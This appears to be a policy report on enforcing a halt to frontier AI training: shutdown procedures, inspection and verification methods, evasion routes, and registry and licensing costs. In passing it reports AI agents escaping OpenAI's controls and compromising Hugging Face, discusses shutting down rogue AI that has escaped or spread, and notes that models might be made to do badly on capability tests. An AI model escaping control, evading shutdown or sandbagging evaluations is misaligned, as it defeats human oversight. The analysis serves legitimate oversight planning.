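Suppose a cloud company in Texas has a licensed cluster of 60,000 H100-equivalents. A frontier developer rents 45,000 of them, using 30,000 for training and experiments and 15,000 to serve its customers. A hospital network and some smaller businesses rent the rest. Both the cloud company and the developer hold licenses, and their contract repeats the licenses' suspension terms.

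The president declares an emergency at nine in the morning, and the agency sends a level 2 order to the two companies' duty officers. It also notifies every other licensed operator, so that the developer cannot move the work elsewhere. The developer saves its unfinished run and stops the jobs on the 30,000 chips by one o'clock. If the developer refuses, the cloud company has to cut off those chips itself, and its contract protects it from a lawsuit for doing so. The shutdown does not disrupt the hospital's work. Inspectors arrive that afternoon to compare the job records with the power and network readings.

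At $2 an hour each, the idle chips would normally bring in $1.44 million a day in rent. The developer must keep paying under the contract for the first 45 days, about $65 million in total, so the cloud company has little reason to resist the order. After that, the developer can stop paying, and the government covers the cloud company's costs for the idle chips. If these costs are half the rent, a 90-day renewal costs the government about $65 million.

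The developer appeals on day 8, arguing that 6,000 of the chips were only fine-tuning an existing model to answer customers better. The agency has until day 38 to decide. The license exempts answering customers but doesn't mention fine-tuning, so the agency could reasonably decide either way. It lets the developer restart 1,000 chips for security fixes if inspectors can see the job records, and keeps the other 5,000 idle. The developer can take that decision to court, but the 5,000 chips stay idle while the judge considers it.

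On day 60, the cloud company defaults on a loan and its lender wants to sell the servers to a buyer in another state. The agency approves the sale after the buyer gets a license for its site. The order still applies to the chips when they arrive, and the buyer can check the registry to see which ones it can switch on.

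## Stopping work at known sites and checking that it has stopped

Once a halt order reaches a site that officials know about, stopping the chips is fairly easy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls shutting down AI systems that run only in data centers "relatively technically straightforward." Stopping only some of the work is harder, and so is proving to a suspicious outsider that the work has stopped.

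### What the operator does

The operator should cut the training chips' outside network connections before anyone saves the work. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, and a connection running at 100 gigabits per second could copy it to another site in under three minutes. A developer with four hours to comply, as in the model license, would have time to send its unfinished model abroad. The operator should also cancel the access keys that let the tenant's staff and software start new jobs.

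The developer then saves the run and stops it. Developers already save large runs regularly in case hardware fails, so stopping this way loses little work. But anyone who obtained the saved copy could resume the run elsewhere, so inspectors should keep it under seal until the halt ends.

If the order exempts customer services, the operator must stop training while keeping those services running. The two may share storage or a login system, and the operator may discover this only after cutting off the shared system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists among its open questions the similar problem of isolating compromised parts of a system while critical functions keep running.

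Data centers should power down in stages. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid, removing 3.8 gigawatts of demand. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that this was the largest such event in the history of the regional grid operator, PJM. The chips used by the five leading American developers probably drew about 8 gigawatts at the end of 2025, including the servers and buildings that house them. Stopping them all in the same minute would remove about twice as much demand, though from several grids, so data centers should agree on a schedule with grid operators beforehand.

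Officials cannot count on cutting the power from outside. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe six increasingly drastic responses to an AI system that has escaped control, from closer monitoring to disconnecting a site from the grid. They consider disconnection a weak backstop because backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection, and because no US authority could lawfully cut the power quickly. Existing emergency orders have a different purpose. One from October, described in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026), lets a distributor direct large customers to use backup power, which leaves the chips running. Inspectors therefore need to be in the building to see the operator disconnect the generators and batteries too.

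Finally, inspectors seal the equipment and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. A seal only shows whether someone has opened it, so inspectors have to check it often enough to catch a banned training run before it finishes. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need 58 days to repeat a leading training run of 2025, but less than three hours to reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Weekly visits might be enough to enforce a halt on record-breaking runs, but enforcing MIRI's ceiling would need live cameras and guards.

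Much current work on stopping AI concerns a single misbehaving system. Most of the laws in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of legal powers to halt AI, target a particular AI system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after AI agents escaped its controls and compromised the platform Hugging Face. These procedures could help a company obey a halt order faster, but they would not show an inspector that it had obeyed.

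### Three forms of halt

What inspectors have to check depends on how much work the halt allows.

| Work allowed | What inspectors must establish | Most useful evidence | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No chip is running | Power and heat readings, seals, cameras | Run some chips on a hidden power supply |
| Serving existing models to customers | The chips run only approved models, and only for customers | Network limits, job logs, traffic records, repeated samples of work | Label training or data generation as customer service |
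| Approved research too | Each experiment stays within its approved purpose | Resident inspectors, access to code, interviews, published results | Do banned research inside an approved project |

A full shutdown is by far the easiest to check. A site with 100,000 H100s normally draws about 140 megawatts, and almost none when the chips are off. If 1,000 chips were still running, they would draw about 1.4 megawatts, which a meter should show. A hidden generator could bypass the meter, but the chips would still give off heat. As a fallback, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require chips to be off if inspectors cannot tell whether they are doing forbidden work.

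If a site is allowed to keep serving existing models, power readings are less useful, because chips also draw a lot of power when answering customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to tell from power use what the chips are doing if a government was trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about limiting network speed. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. In a common training method, each group processes different data, and the groups exchange their weight changes after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange is about 2 terabytes, which would take over four hours on a link of 1 gigabit per second. Answering customers in text might need only a few megabits per second.

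Newer training methods that need a hundredth of the bandwidth would cut the exchange to under three minutes. Inspectors could then lower the limit to 10 megabits, which would still be enough for text but probably not for video. But no network limit prevents training inside a group. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s would take nine days to perform 10^23 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows for further training of an existing model. Inspectors also cannot use a network limit to tell whether a model is writing text for a customer or for a future training run.

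Job logs can fill some of these gaps if inspectors rerun samples of the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic into and out of a cluster, which would give inspectors evidence to compare with the declarations. They would then add up the chip time they could not confirm. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors confirm 99% of that, the unconfirmed 1% is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 2% of a leading 2025 training run but eight times MIRI's ceiling. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater could combine such unconfirmed chip time with chips at undeclared sites.

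Checking approved research requires people who understand it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) suggests placing similar monitors inside a company such as OpenAI to confirm that it had given up frontier training. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP, after checking that its code used only methods on an approved list. Checking code against a list is easier than judging a researcher's intentions, but it could delay new methods that make AI safer.

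Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacles to inspections or to controls on whole data centers. They think embedded auditors would take significant effort to put into practice, and that monitoring by software or by the chips themselves has no working prototypes. Their top grade for data-center controls seems generous, because these controls include identifying a data center's work from outside measurements, which Scher and Thiergart expected to be difficult.

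The more work a halt allows, the harder it is to check, because violations look more like permitted work. If every chip must be off, inspectors only have to detect activity, but if some research continues, they may need to read the code that a company most wants to keep secret.

Checking that work has stopped gets harder as models become more capable. MIRI notes in its draft that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research. In August 2025, MIRI thought existing models were not capable enough for this to matter much, but models have improved greatly since then. Scher points out that if AI systems did most AI research, inspectors could no longer rely on tracking a few thousand human researchers.

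### Requiring companies to serve outside customers

Another way to enforce a halt is to regulate how companies divide their computing power. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that each frontier company use a minimum share of its computing power to run models for outside customers. A 100% minimum would amount to a pause, because any chip not serving customers would have to sit idle. The company would keep its revenue, and nobody would have to decide which research is safe.

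The group sees a pause as a stopgap. It would next require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for improving their models. Auditors from the government or a third party would have about as much access as a privileged employee, and would check that work labeled as serving customers was actually for customers. If penalties were harsh enough, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient.

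For safety research, auditors would mainly check that the company published its code and results, with some exceptions. A company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful. The group therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5% and adjusting the rules before raising it.

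The group developed these ideas in about a week and admits several other weaknesses. A company could generate training data before a pause and use it afterward, and its staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. An outside firm could also pose as a customer, use the model to produce training data and send it to the company. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, but auditors would have to check that too. If the government adjusted the required shares based on the models' capabilities, companies might make their models do badly on tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

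A fixed percentage also allows more research as a company buys more chips. At the end of 2025, 5% of OpenAI's computing power was about 87,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about ten weeks. If a company had to cut research from half of its chips to 5%, but its total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, its computing power for research would return to the original level in two and a half years. The 70% version would slow development, but halting it would require the 100% version.

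### What a halt on large training leaves alone

A ban on large training runs would still let developers improve existing models through further training. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training is one five-thousandth of the compute used in a leading 2025 run. Even so, 16 unmonitored H100s could reach it in about ten weeks, so the limit would prevent only very large modifications.

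Developers can also get better results from a model without changing it, by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies and choosing the best answer. MIRI's draft cites OpenAI's o-series models, which reason at length before answering, as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. These methods would look to an inspector like ordinary use of the model by customers. A government could cap the number of chips that one customer may use at a time, but that would also limit useful work, such as long scientific calculations.

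Research on algorithms is the hardest to stop because some of it needs very little hardware. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An inspector in a data center could easily miss the next such idea. The research ban MIRI proposes would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and Scher calls checking compliance one of the plan's weak points.

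### A drill without a halt

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a shutdown is more likely to work when a system has clear boundaries and people have tested the procedure. A government can test the procedure without ordering a halt. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting its pacing rules now, or at least the methods for checking compliance.

Suppose the agency picks a licensed site at random and gets the Texas cluster from the earlier example, which has 60,000 H100-equivalents. The agency could run the following drill.

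| Time after the first call | What happens | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The duty officer answers and receives an order to stop 6,000 training chips | Nobody with authority to act has answered |
| 1 hour | The company lists its tenants and cuts the 6,000 chips' outside links | The list is late or wrong, or a link still works |
| 2 hours | Inspectors arrive and start checking 3,000 chips drawn from the registry and 300 picked from the racks | They cannot account for every one within a day |
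| 4 hours | The company has saved the jobs and switched off the 6,000 chips | A job is still running, an exempt service has failed, or the drop in power is well short of the expected 8 megawatts |
| 10 hours | Inspectors check the seals and let the work restart | Someone has broken a seal, or the work has resumed elsewhere |
| 1 week | The agency reports each discrepancy as a late update, a clerical error or unexplained | Any discrepancy remains unexplained |

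At $2 an hour per chip, the idle time would cost at most $120,000. If all 3,000 registry entries they check are correct, officials can be 95% confident that no more than about 60 of the site's 60,000 entries are false. They use the 300 chips picked from the racks to look for unregistered hardware.

The drill should also include a planted violation, because otherwise it would show only how quickly an honest company can follow instructions. Before the inspectors arrive, one trusted manager could label a training job on 128 chips as customer service. Someone posing as the tenant could also try to rent chips from another cloud company to continue the suspended work.

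A company that answers the phone late can fix the problem and repeat the test within a month. The whole drill should fail if a chip is missing without explanation, inspectors overlook the planted job, or the suspended work restarts elsewhere, because any of these could let someone evade a real halt. It should also fail if an exempt service goes down, since officials might hesitate to issue a real order that could disrupt a hospital.

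One successful drill is weak evidence about other sites. If 20 randomly chosen sites all passed, officials could be 95% confident that at least 86% of licensed sites would pass. To be equally confident that at least 95% would pass, they would need 59 passes in a row.

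## What registries and licenses cost when no halt is in force

A government could keep a chip registry, inspect data centers and hold shutdown drills for decades without ever ordering a halt. These measures would cost money every year, and some are much more burdensome than others. Registering a chip is mostly paperwork. Licensing also takes staff and time, and forced relocation takes a working machine away from its owner for weeks or months.

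| Measure | Who pays | Rough cost in the United States | What happens if the government changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Taxpayers, or owners through fees | $90 million a year | It can stop collecting and delete the records, but cannot undo a leak |
| Licensing and inspection | Taxpayers or license fees for the agency, operators for compliance | $240 million a year for the agency, $800 million for operators | Most costs end at once, though small companies that left the market may not return |
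| Forced relocation of small clusters | Owners, unless the government compensates them | $1 billion once in lost use, or $11 billion to buy the chips | Owners can take their chips back, but may no longer have the room, power or staff for them |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because nobody has ever run a chip inspectorate.

### A budget for the agency

The closest comparison for staff costs is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to raise the bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and its enforcement staff from 299 positions to 669. The requested budget comes to about $450,000 per position, which presumably covers pay, travel and offices. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) spends about $374,000 per full-time employee on keeping prescription drugs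 off the black market, according to Department of Justice figures for 2027.

The budget below assumes that the United States has 36 million H100-equivalents, 72% of a world total of 50 million, on about 25 million physical chips. About 99% of this computing power is in 400 sites that need a license, and the rest is in 3,600 small sites with 100 H100-equivalents each. Each staff position costs $450,000 a year.

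| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registry database | $1 per chip | $25 million |
| Registry staff | 150 people to check owners' identities and follow up discrepancies | $68 million |
| Inspectors for licensed sites | 6 visits a year to each site, 12 inspector-days per visit, 100 days on site per inspector: 288 people | $130 million |
| Inspectors for small sites | A tenth of the sites each year, 2 inspector-days per visit: 7 people | $3 million |
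| Licensing engineers, investigators, lawyers and managers | 155 people | $70 million |
| Seals, cameras and power meters | $100,000 per licensed site | $40 million |
| Total | 600 people | About $335 million |

The cost of nuclear inspections provides a check on this total. Nuclear verification costs the International Atomic Energy Agency €171.4 million a year, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reports. A day on site therefore costs about €12,000, including headquarters work. At that rate, and at $1.15 to the euro, the 29,520 inspector-days in the chip budget would cost about $415 million, somewhat more than the estimate.

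$335 million is very little for the industry. It equals about four hours of the capital investment that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026, or $9 a year for each H100-equivalent, which rents for about $2 an hour. But it is a lot for the government, because it exceeds the bureau's entire 2026 budget, which *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts at $235 million.

Congress has so far considered a much smaller program. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost BIS $12 million through 2031, enough for ten employees. They would write rules, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but they would not inspect American data centers.

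More money would not guarantee good inspections. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), BIS struggled to identify high-risk shipments to check when it enforced controls on Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023. It also struggled to record what the checks found and to follow up on violations. A chip agency with the same problems could make every scheduled visit and still miss the highest-risk sites.

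The agency could charge owners fees, as the DEA charges the companies and doctors it registers. This would also protect it from budget cuts. An international inspectorate that relied on members' dues would have less secure funding. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* reported that €124.2 million of the IAEA's 2025 dues, nearly a third, was still unpaid. That equals almost three-quarters of what the IAEA spends on verification.

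### What license holders would pay

Operators would probably spend more than the agency. Suppose each licensed site needs five people at $250,000 each to keep records and deal with inspectors, plus $750,000 a year for lawyers, extra security and the annual drill. That is $2 million a year per site, or $800 million for all 400. Monitoring equipment could cost more. Plan A's proponents expect it to add 0.1–1% to the price of a new data center. That would be $1–10 billion a year if it applied to all of the almost $1 trillion the world is spending on data centers in 2026.

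A fixed compliance cost of $2 million favors large companies. A site with 100,000 H100s earns about $1.75 billion a year at $2 per chip per hour, so compliance would take 0.1% of its revenue. A cluster of 5,000, the smallest that would need the model license, earns $88 million and would lose 2.3%. A company with 4,900 chips might decide not to buy another 100 in order to avoid needing the license.

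Lawmakers can soften this by phasing in the duties as a company grows. The UK faced a similar choice in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would regulate data centers to protect them from attacks and outages. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the government says it chose the thresholds to cover the sites whose disruption would do the most harm without burdening smaller operators.

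Licensing delays could cost far more than compliance. If 100,000 installed H100s sat idle for 60 days while officials considered a license, the owner would lose $288 million in rent, or as much as 144 years of compliance costs. The model license is meant to avoid this by having companies notify the agency before they build. Construction usually takes 18 to 36 months, so a 60-day review would delay no one if it started early and finished on time.

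The agency is much less certain to finish on time. Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle. A licensing law could therefore give a company a provisional license automatically if the agency missed its deadline. The agency would lose some control over new sites, but it could still inspect them and suspend work there.

### Moving small clusters

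Forced relocation is the hardest measure to justify while no halt is in force. If small American sites hold 360,000 H100-equivalents and each chip is out of use for 60 days during the move, the owners lose about $1 billion in computing time, three times the agency's yearly budget. Transport, damage and rent at the new site would add to that. The government could instead buy the chips for about $11 billion at mid-2025 prices, and perhaps much less today, but a university that sold its cluster would still need other computing power.

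These sites hold only about 1% of the country's AI computing power. Registering their chips would cost a small fraction of what moving them would, and the government could still move them later. A government that wanted fewer small clusters in the meantime could offer owners cheap space in a monitored site when they next replaced their chips, so that nobody had to move a working machine.

### Export sales and foreign chips

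Chipmakers seem more worried about losing foreign customers than about paperwork at home. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, makes their case in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. The act, a 2025 proposal that the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) also opposed, would let American customers buy advanced chips before companies could export them. Howell argues that its paperwork would slow deliveries, and that earlier controls have already made American companies design weaker chips for foreign markets. He expects China and other countries to respond with products that contain no American technology. He also quotes David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, as saying that "excessive bureaucratic delays are a gift for Huawei."

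Howell gives no figure for the sales at risk, and his evidence mostly concerns rules that restrict exports. A registry, by contrast, doesn't stop a sale, and it doesn't delay one if the seller can ship a chip immediately and report it within a week. Lost exports would probably cost little at the moment, because a memory shortage limits how many chips the industry can finish, and a chip that one buyer turns down can be sold to another. That could change quickly if supply caught up with demand.

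Looser rules may not keep Chinese buyers for American chipmakers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies does not appear to have changed China's push to make its own chips. The risk of losing buyers is more serious in countries that could buy from either the US or China. Howell expects Chinese chipmakers to compete there soon.

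Those buyers might distrust a chip that reports its location to Washington. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven" features could undermine trust in American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would look like American control over other countries' AI.

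Six other companies, by contrast, told congressional leaders that better checks would increase sales and speed up export approvals by reassuring buyers and sellers that they were obeying the rules, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A policy paper from rebuilding.tech similarly argues that the government can keep more foreign markets open if it makes sales conditional on location checks.

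Both sides are predicting how customers will behave. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to make cloud companies abroad install its tracking software may provide some evidence. If those customers keep buying, it will be harder to argue that tracking drives people away, though some may accept tracking more readily from a supplier than from a government.

Chips with a built-in off switch would be much harder to sell abroad than chips with a location check. CSIS notes that the draft Chip Security Act forbids features that could disable a chip without due process. Plan A's long-term goal is software that would let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time, which is what wary foreign buyers fear. An off switch would also be hard to reverse, because repealing the law that required it would not change the chips already sold. A suspension clause in an operator's license avoids both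 problems, because it binds a company inside the country and ends if the law is repealed.

### Security risks

A spy who obtained a complete register could learn which companies rent which chips in which buildings, and a saboteur could use it to choose targets. If a government also moved chips into fewer sites, each site would be worth more to an attacker.

Large sites are already easy to find, however. Epoch AI's public map covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, and a foreign intelligence agency can probably locate more. A stolen register would mainly add the names of tenants, the exact hardware in each building and the addresses of small sites, so those entries need the most protection.

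Congress has protected similar records before. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 4346* (2022) describes a federal database of supply-chain information. Companies could contribute to it, and state and local disclosure laws would not apply to what they submitted. A chip registry would need at least that protection and an exemption from federal disclosure rules.

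The government could also split the records. One office might hold the addresses and another the chip identifiers and owners, with only a code number linking them. Operators could keep the live lists of tenants themselves and hand them over within an hour when asked, as the model license requires. A thief would then have to break into several systems. Splitting the records would also slow down officials who need them urgently, so the yearly drill should test whether the agency can put them together quickly enough.

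Moving every small American cluster into the large sites would add little to the danger, because it would make those sites only about 1% bigger. The industry has already concentrated most of its chips in large sites for its own reasons. The moved chips might even be safer, since a guarded data center is harder to rob than a university basement.

Some people who design international agreements want the sites to be vulnerable. Carlsmith suggests that governments might build approved data centers where a rival could strike them if cooperation broke down, because each side would then have less reason to cheat. That could make sense in a treaty with China, but a country with no treaty would expose its data centers to attack without getting anything in return.

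### Would it be a surveillance state?

Many critics of Plan A said its chip rules would require an Orwellian surveillance state. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed small parts of Plan A, replied in 2026 by comparing the chip rules to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register, admit inspectors and protect their stock from theft, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can read. Most people who don't make or sell these drugs barely notice the rules. He thinks chip factories would be easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies.

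Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. He also thinks they would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying its regulations are. These percentiles are mostly a judgment. His first estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted said from the 20th to the 95th.

The DEA's drug program regulates over 2 million registrants, according to the Department of Justice, so it costs about $340 per registrant. The chip agency would cover about 4,000 sites and spend $84,000 on each. Chip rules would affect far fewer people than drug rules but burden each of them much more. Drug rules also cause trouble for people who have done nothing wrong. Alexander, a psychiatrist, says that his patients often miss prescriptions because of mix-ups, and that there are occasional crippling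 shortages.

He also points out that the Trump administration introduced several similar chip rules in January 2026, and that few people complained. Chipmakers have to identify their customers and their customers' customers, vouch for the physical security of the chips and send them to an outside laboratory for testing. But those rules came with a policy of allowing certain chips to be sold to China, and a company can avoid them by not making such sales. A domestic registry would cover everyone who owned enough chips.

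Several of Alexander's readers were more worried about their own computers than about data centers. One builds powerful home machines from old server parts and feared having to register them. Another objected that ordinary hardware will eventually be faster than today's specialized hardware. A third expected chipmakers to design products just below any limit, and regulators to respond by widening the rules until they covered nearly every computer.

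Plan A would leave phones and laptops alone for now. It estimates that someone would need to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, governments might limit it through tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander expects that point to come in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

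The readers with home servers have a better case than the owners of laptops. According to Alexander, the price of a given amount of chip speed falls by 30% a year. At that rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in mid-2025 would cost about $20,000 in mid-2034, which a keen hobbyist could afford. A fixed limit of 16 would then apply to hardware in some private homes. Raising the limit would be awkward, because better algorithms would by then have made 16 chips more useful for forbidden training. The model license's threshold of 5,000 is much less likely to affect hobbyists, since that many H100-equivalents would still cost about $6 million.

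Alexander concedes that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a real loss of freedom. Plan A would instead make companies publish their algorithms, so that others with enough chips could build something comparable. He worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban and leave out the publication rule. Neither a registry nor a cluster license requires such a ban.

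### Who gets to say stop

Carlsmith is more worried about who ends up controlling AI. He sees less danger in an ordinary domestic regulator, because it can say "stop" and "go" without having its own AI. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes without building them, and companies still compete to sell them.

This separation is much harder to maintain between rival countries. To judge whether a new model is safe, a reviewer may need to see the developer's most valuable secrets. The United States would expect any Chinese staff at an international body to pass those secrets on, and China would presumably expect the same of Americans. If governments cannot find a reviewer they all trust, they may merge their AI projects, or a single country may become strong enough to impose limits on everyone else. Either way, very few people would control the most powerful systems.

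Carlsmith also thinks that reliably finding secret research on algorithms would take much scarier surveillance than anything needed for chips. Chip controls look fairly mild by comparison, but a government that came to rely on them might want to watch researchers more closely as better algorithms made small numbers of chips more dangerous.

A national registry and license fall mostly on the safer side of his distinction, but officials could still abuse them. A president who can suspend any large cluster can threaten a company that has criticized the administration. The government's June 2026 order against Anthropic, which had no published legal basis, shows how quickly a leading developer may obey. Suspension can also become routine. The DEA issued 41 immediate suspension orders in fiscal year 2025.

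Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making it transparent and giving the rules an expiration date. In the United States, one agency might keep the registry while another ordered suspensions, and the licensing law might lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it. An expiration date risks a gap in legal authority, as happened when the Defense Production Act lapsed for part of the fall of 2025. Congress could reduce that risk by putting an expiration date on the suspension power but not on the registry.

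He adds that AI might concentrate power further if governments did nothing, and that slower development could give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. Alexander sees this as a major attraction of Plan A. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's computing power. But that benefit would come from limiting the leaders, so a registry and a license that nobody has used to limit anything would do little to spread power.

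Carlsmith also worries that democracies could restrain themselves and lose ground to authoritarian countries. Before a halt, that risk depends mainly on how much the rules delay companies. An American company that waits 60 days for a license loses 60 days to its Chinese competitors, but spending an extra 0.1% of its revenue on compliance would hardly slow it down.

### Benefits without a halt

Some of these measures would be useful even if no government ever ordered a halt, most clearly for enforcing export controls. Kessler reports that federal agents helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorses chip tracking purely as a way to stop smuggling to China and other adversaries. One weakness BIS's auditors found was in how it decides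 which sites to visit, and a list of exported chips and their buyers would help it decide.

Fines are unlikely to pay for a chip registry. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, but the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to improve the federal budget by less than $500,000 over ten years, because it would lead to very few additional penalties. The benefit would have to come from keeping chips away from unauthorized users.

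Security planning could justify a list of large sites. Under the British bill, operators would have to notify the regulator Ofcom, provide information about their sites and report serious incidents. The main threshold is a capacity of 1 megawatt per site, about as much as 700 H100s and their servers draw. The UK government says 62% of large British businesses rely on data center services. It estimates that the whole bill, which also covers other industries, would cost businesses a net £137.7 million a year, and considers the protection against attacks and outages worth that cost.

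Grid operators need a similar list. To plan for events like the sudden disconnection in Northern Virginia in July 2026, an operator has to know how much power each site draws, how fast it will grow and when it switches to backup generators. The operator doesn't need serial numbers or tenants' names.

| Measure | Use without a halt | Could that use justify it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Record of exported chips and their buyers | Catching smugglers and choosing whom to inspect | Probably, since a basic version might cost a few million dollars a year |
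| List of large sites, with their power use and backup supply | Planning for attacks, outages and new power lines | Probably, and the UK has proposed much of it for security reasons |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Finding foreign users whom export rules are meant to exclude | Possibly |
| Registry of domestic chips | Recovering stolen chips and tracing those that someone later smuggles abroad | Possibly, if it records only the first sale and later resales |
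| Frequent inspections and shutdown drills | Finding false records and cutting off a tenant whose systems have gone wrong | Doubtful at six visits a year |
| Forced relocation | Better protection against theft | No |

The domestic registry is the hardest measure to judge. Smugglers can buy chips inside the United States and then ship them out, so a record that begins at the border may miss the original purchase. A simple list of owners and serial numbers would help investigators and cost perhaps $90 million a year. But smuggling alone gives little reason to record every tenant and every move between buildings within the country, so supporters would have to justify those additional records as preparation for a halt.

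## What can be improvised in a crisis and what cannot

Paying for a detailed chip registry before a crisis is worthwhile only if officials could not build one after deciding on a halt. In an emergency, with money and the president's attention, they could do some of the work in days, but other parts take years at almost any level of funding. Some of the old sales records they need may also no longer exist.

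### The case for acting early

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI graded the readiness of 35 technical measures that a halt might use. "High" means there is no technological obstacle, "medium" means implementing the measure would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype. The table gives some of their grades and adds a practical obstacle or later development for each.

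| Measure | Readiness in July 2025 | Obstacle or later development |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Records of past sales may be incomplete |
| Inspecting and monitoring data centers | High | Someone has to hire and train the inspectors |
| Shutting down chip factories in a way that others can verify | High | Chips already sold keep running |
| Moving chips into declared data centers | Medium | Receiving sites need space and power |
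| Making chips that can run models but not train them | Medium | Owners would have to replace or convert their existing chips |
| Tracking location with secure features in the chip | Low | Nvidia's software now checks the location of cooperative owners' chips |
| Limiting use with features in the chip | Low | Design and replacement take years |

These grades are preliminary best estimates, and they cover only technology, so a high grade doesn't mean that a government could act quickly. Inspecting a data center, for example, requires no new technology, but it does require inspectors, a right of entry and a list of addresses.

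Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because it "will only become more difficult if delayed." Chip sales have since supported this prediction. At the current growth rate, each year of delay multiplies the number of untraced chips by about two and a half.

The "Last-minute Wake-up" plan assumes that leaders act only after AI has become very capable and done substantial harm. Authorities would first deal with the emergency, which might mean finding the hardware that a runaway AI system was using and demanding proof of identity from anyone renting cloud servers. They would then set up worldwide monitoring of computing power, strictly limit training, ban some research, and perhaps restrict the use of existing models. If they had no good way to check what chips were doing, they might have to switch them off.

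The first stage could fail. Shutting down a data center is fairly easy, but the authors are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI system that had spread across personal computers.

### The case for improvising

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network (Fortune 2026), makes the opposing case in his September 2026 essay *The Scramble*. He expects the decisive period to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy and about 15 advisers chose a course within 13 days. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by comparison, took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect.

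In his sketch, a president becomes alarmed about superintelligence and spends two to four weeks getting a first deal. An interim agreement with China then provides about three more months. It would rely mainly on executive action and require close monitoring of the few data centers where a developer could train an AI able to improve itself. American companies would sign a voluntary charter and check on one another. A more durable agreement would follow, perhaps involving Congress and other countries.

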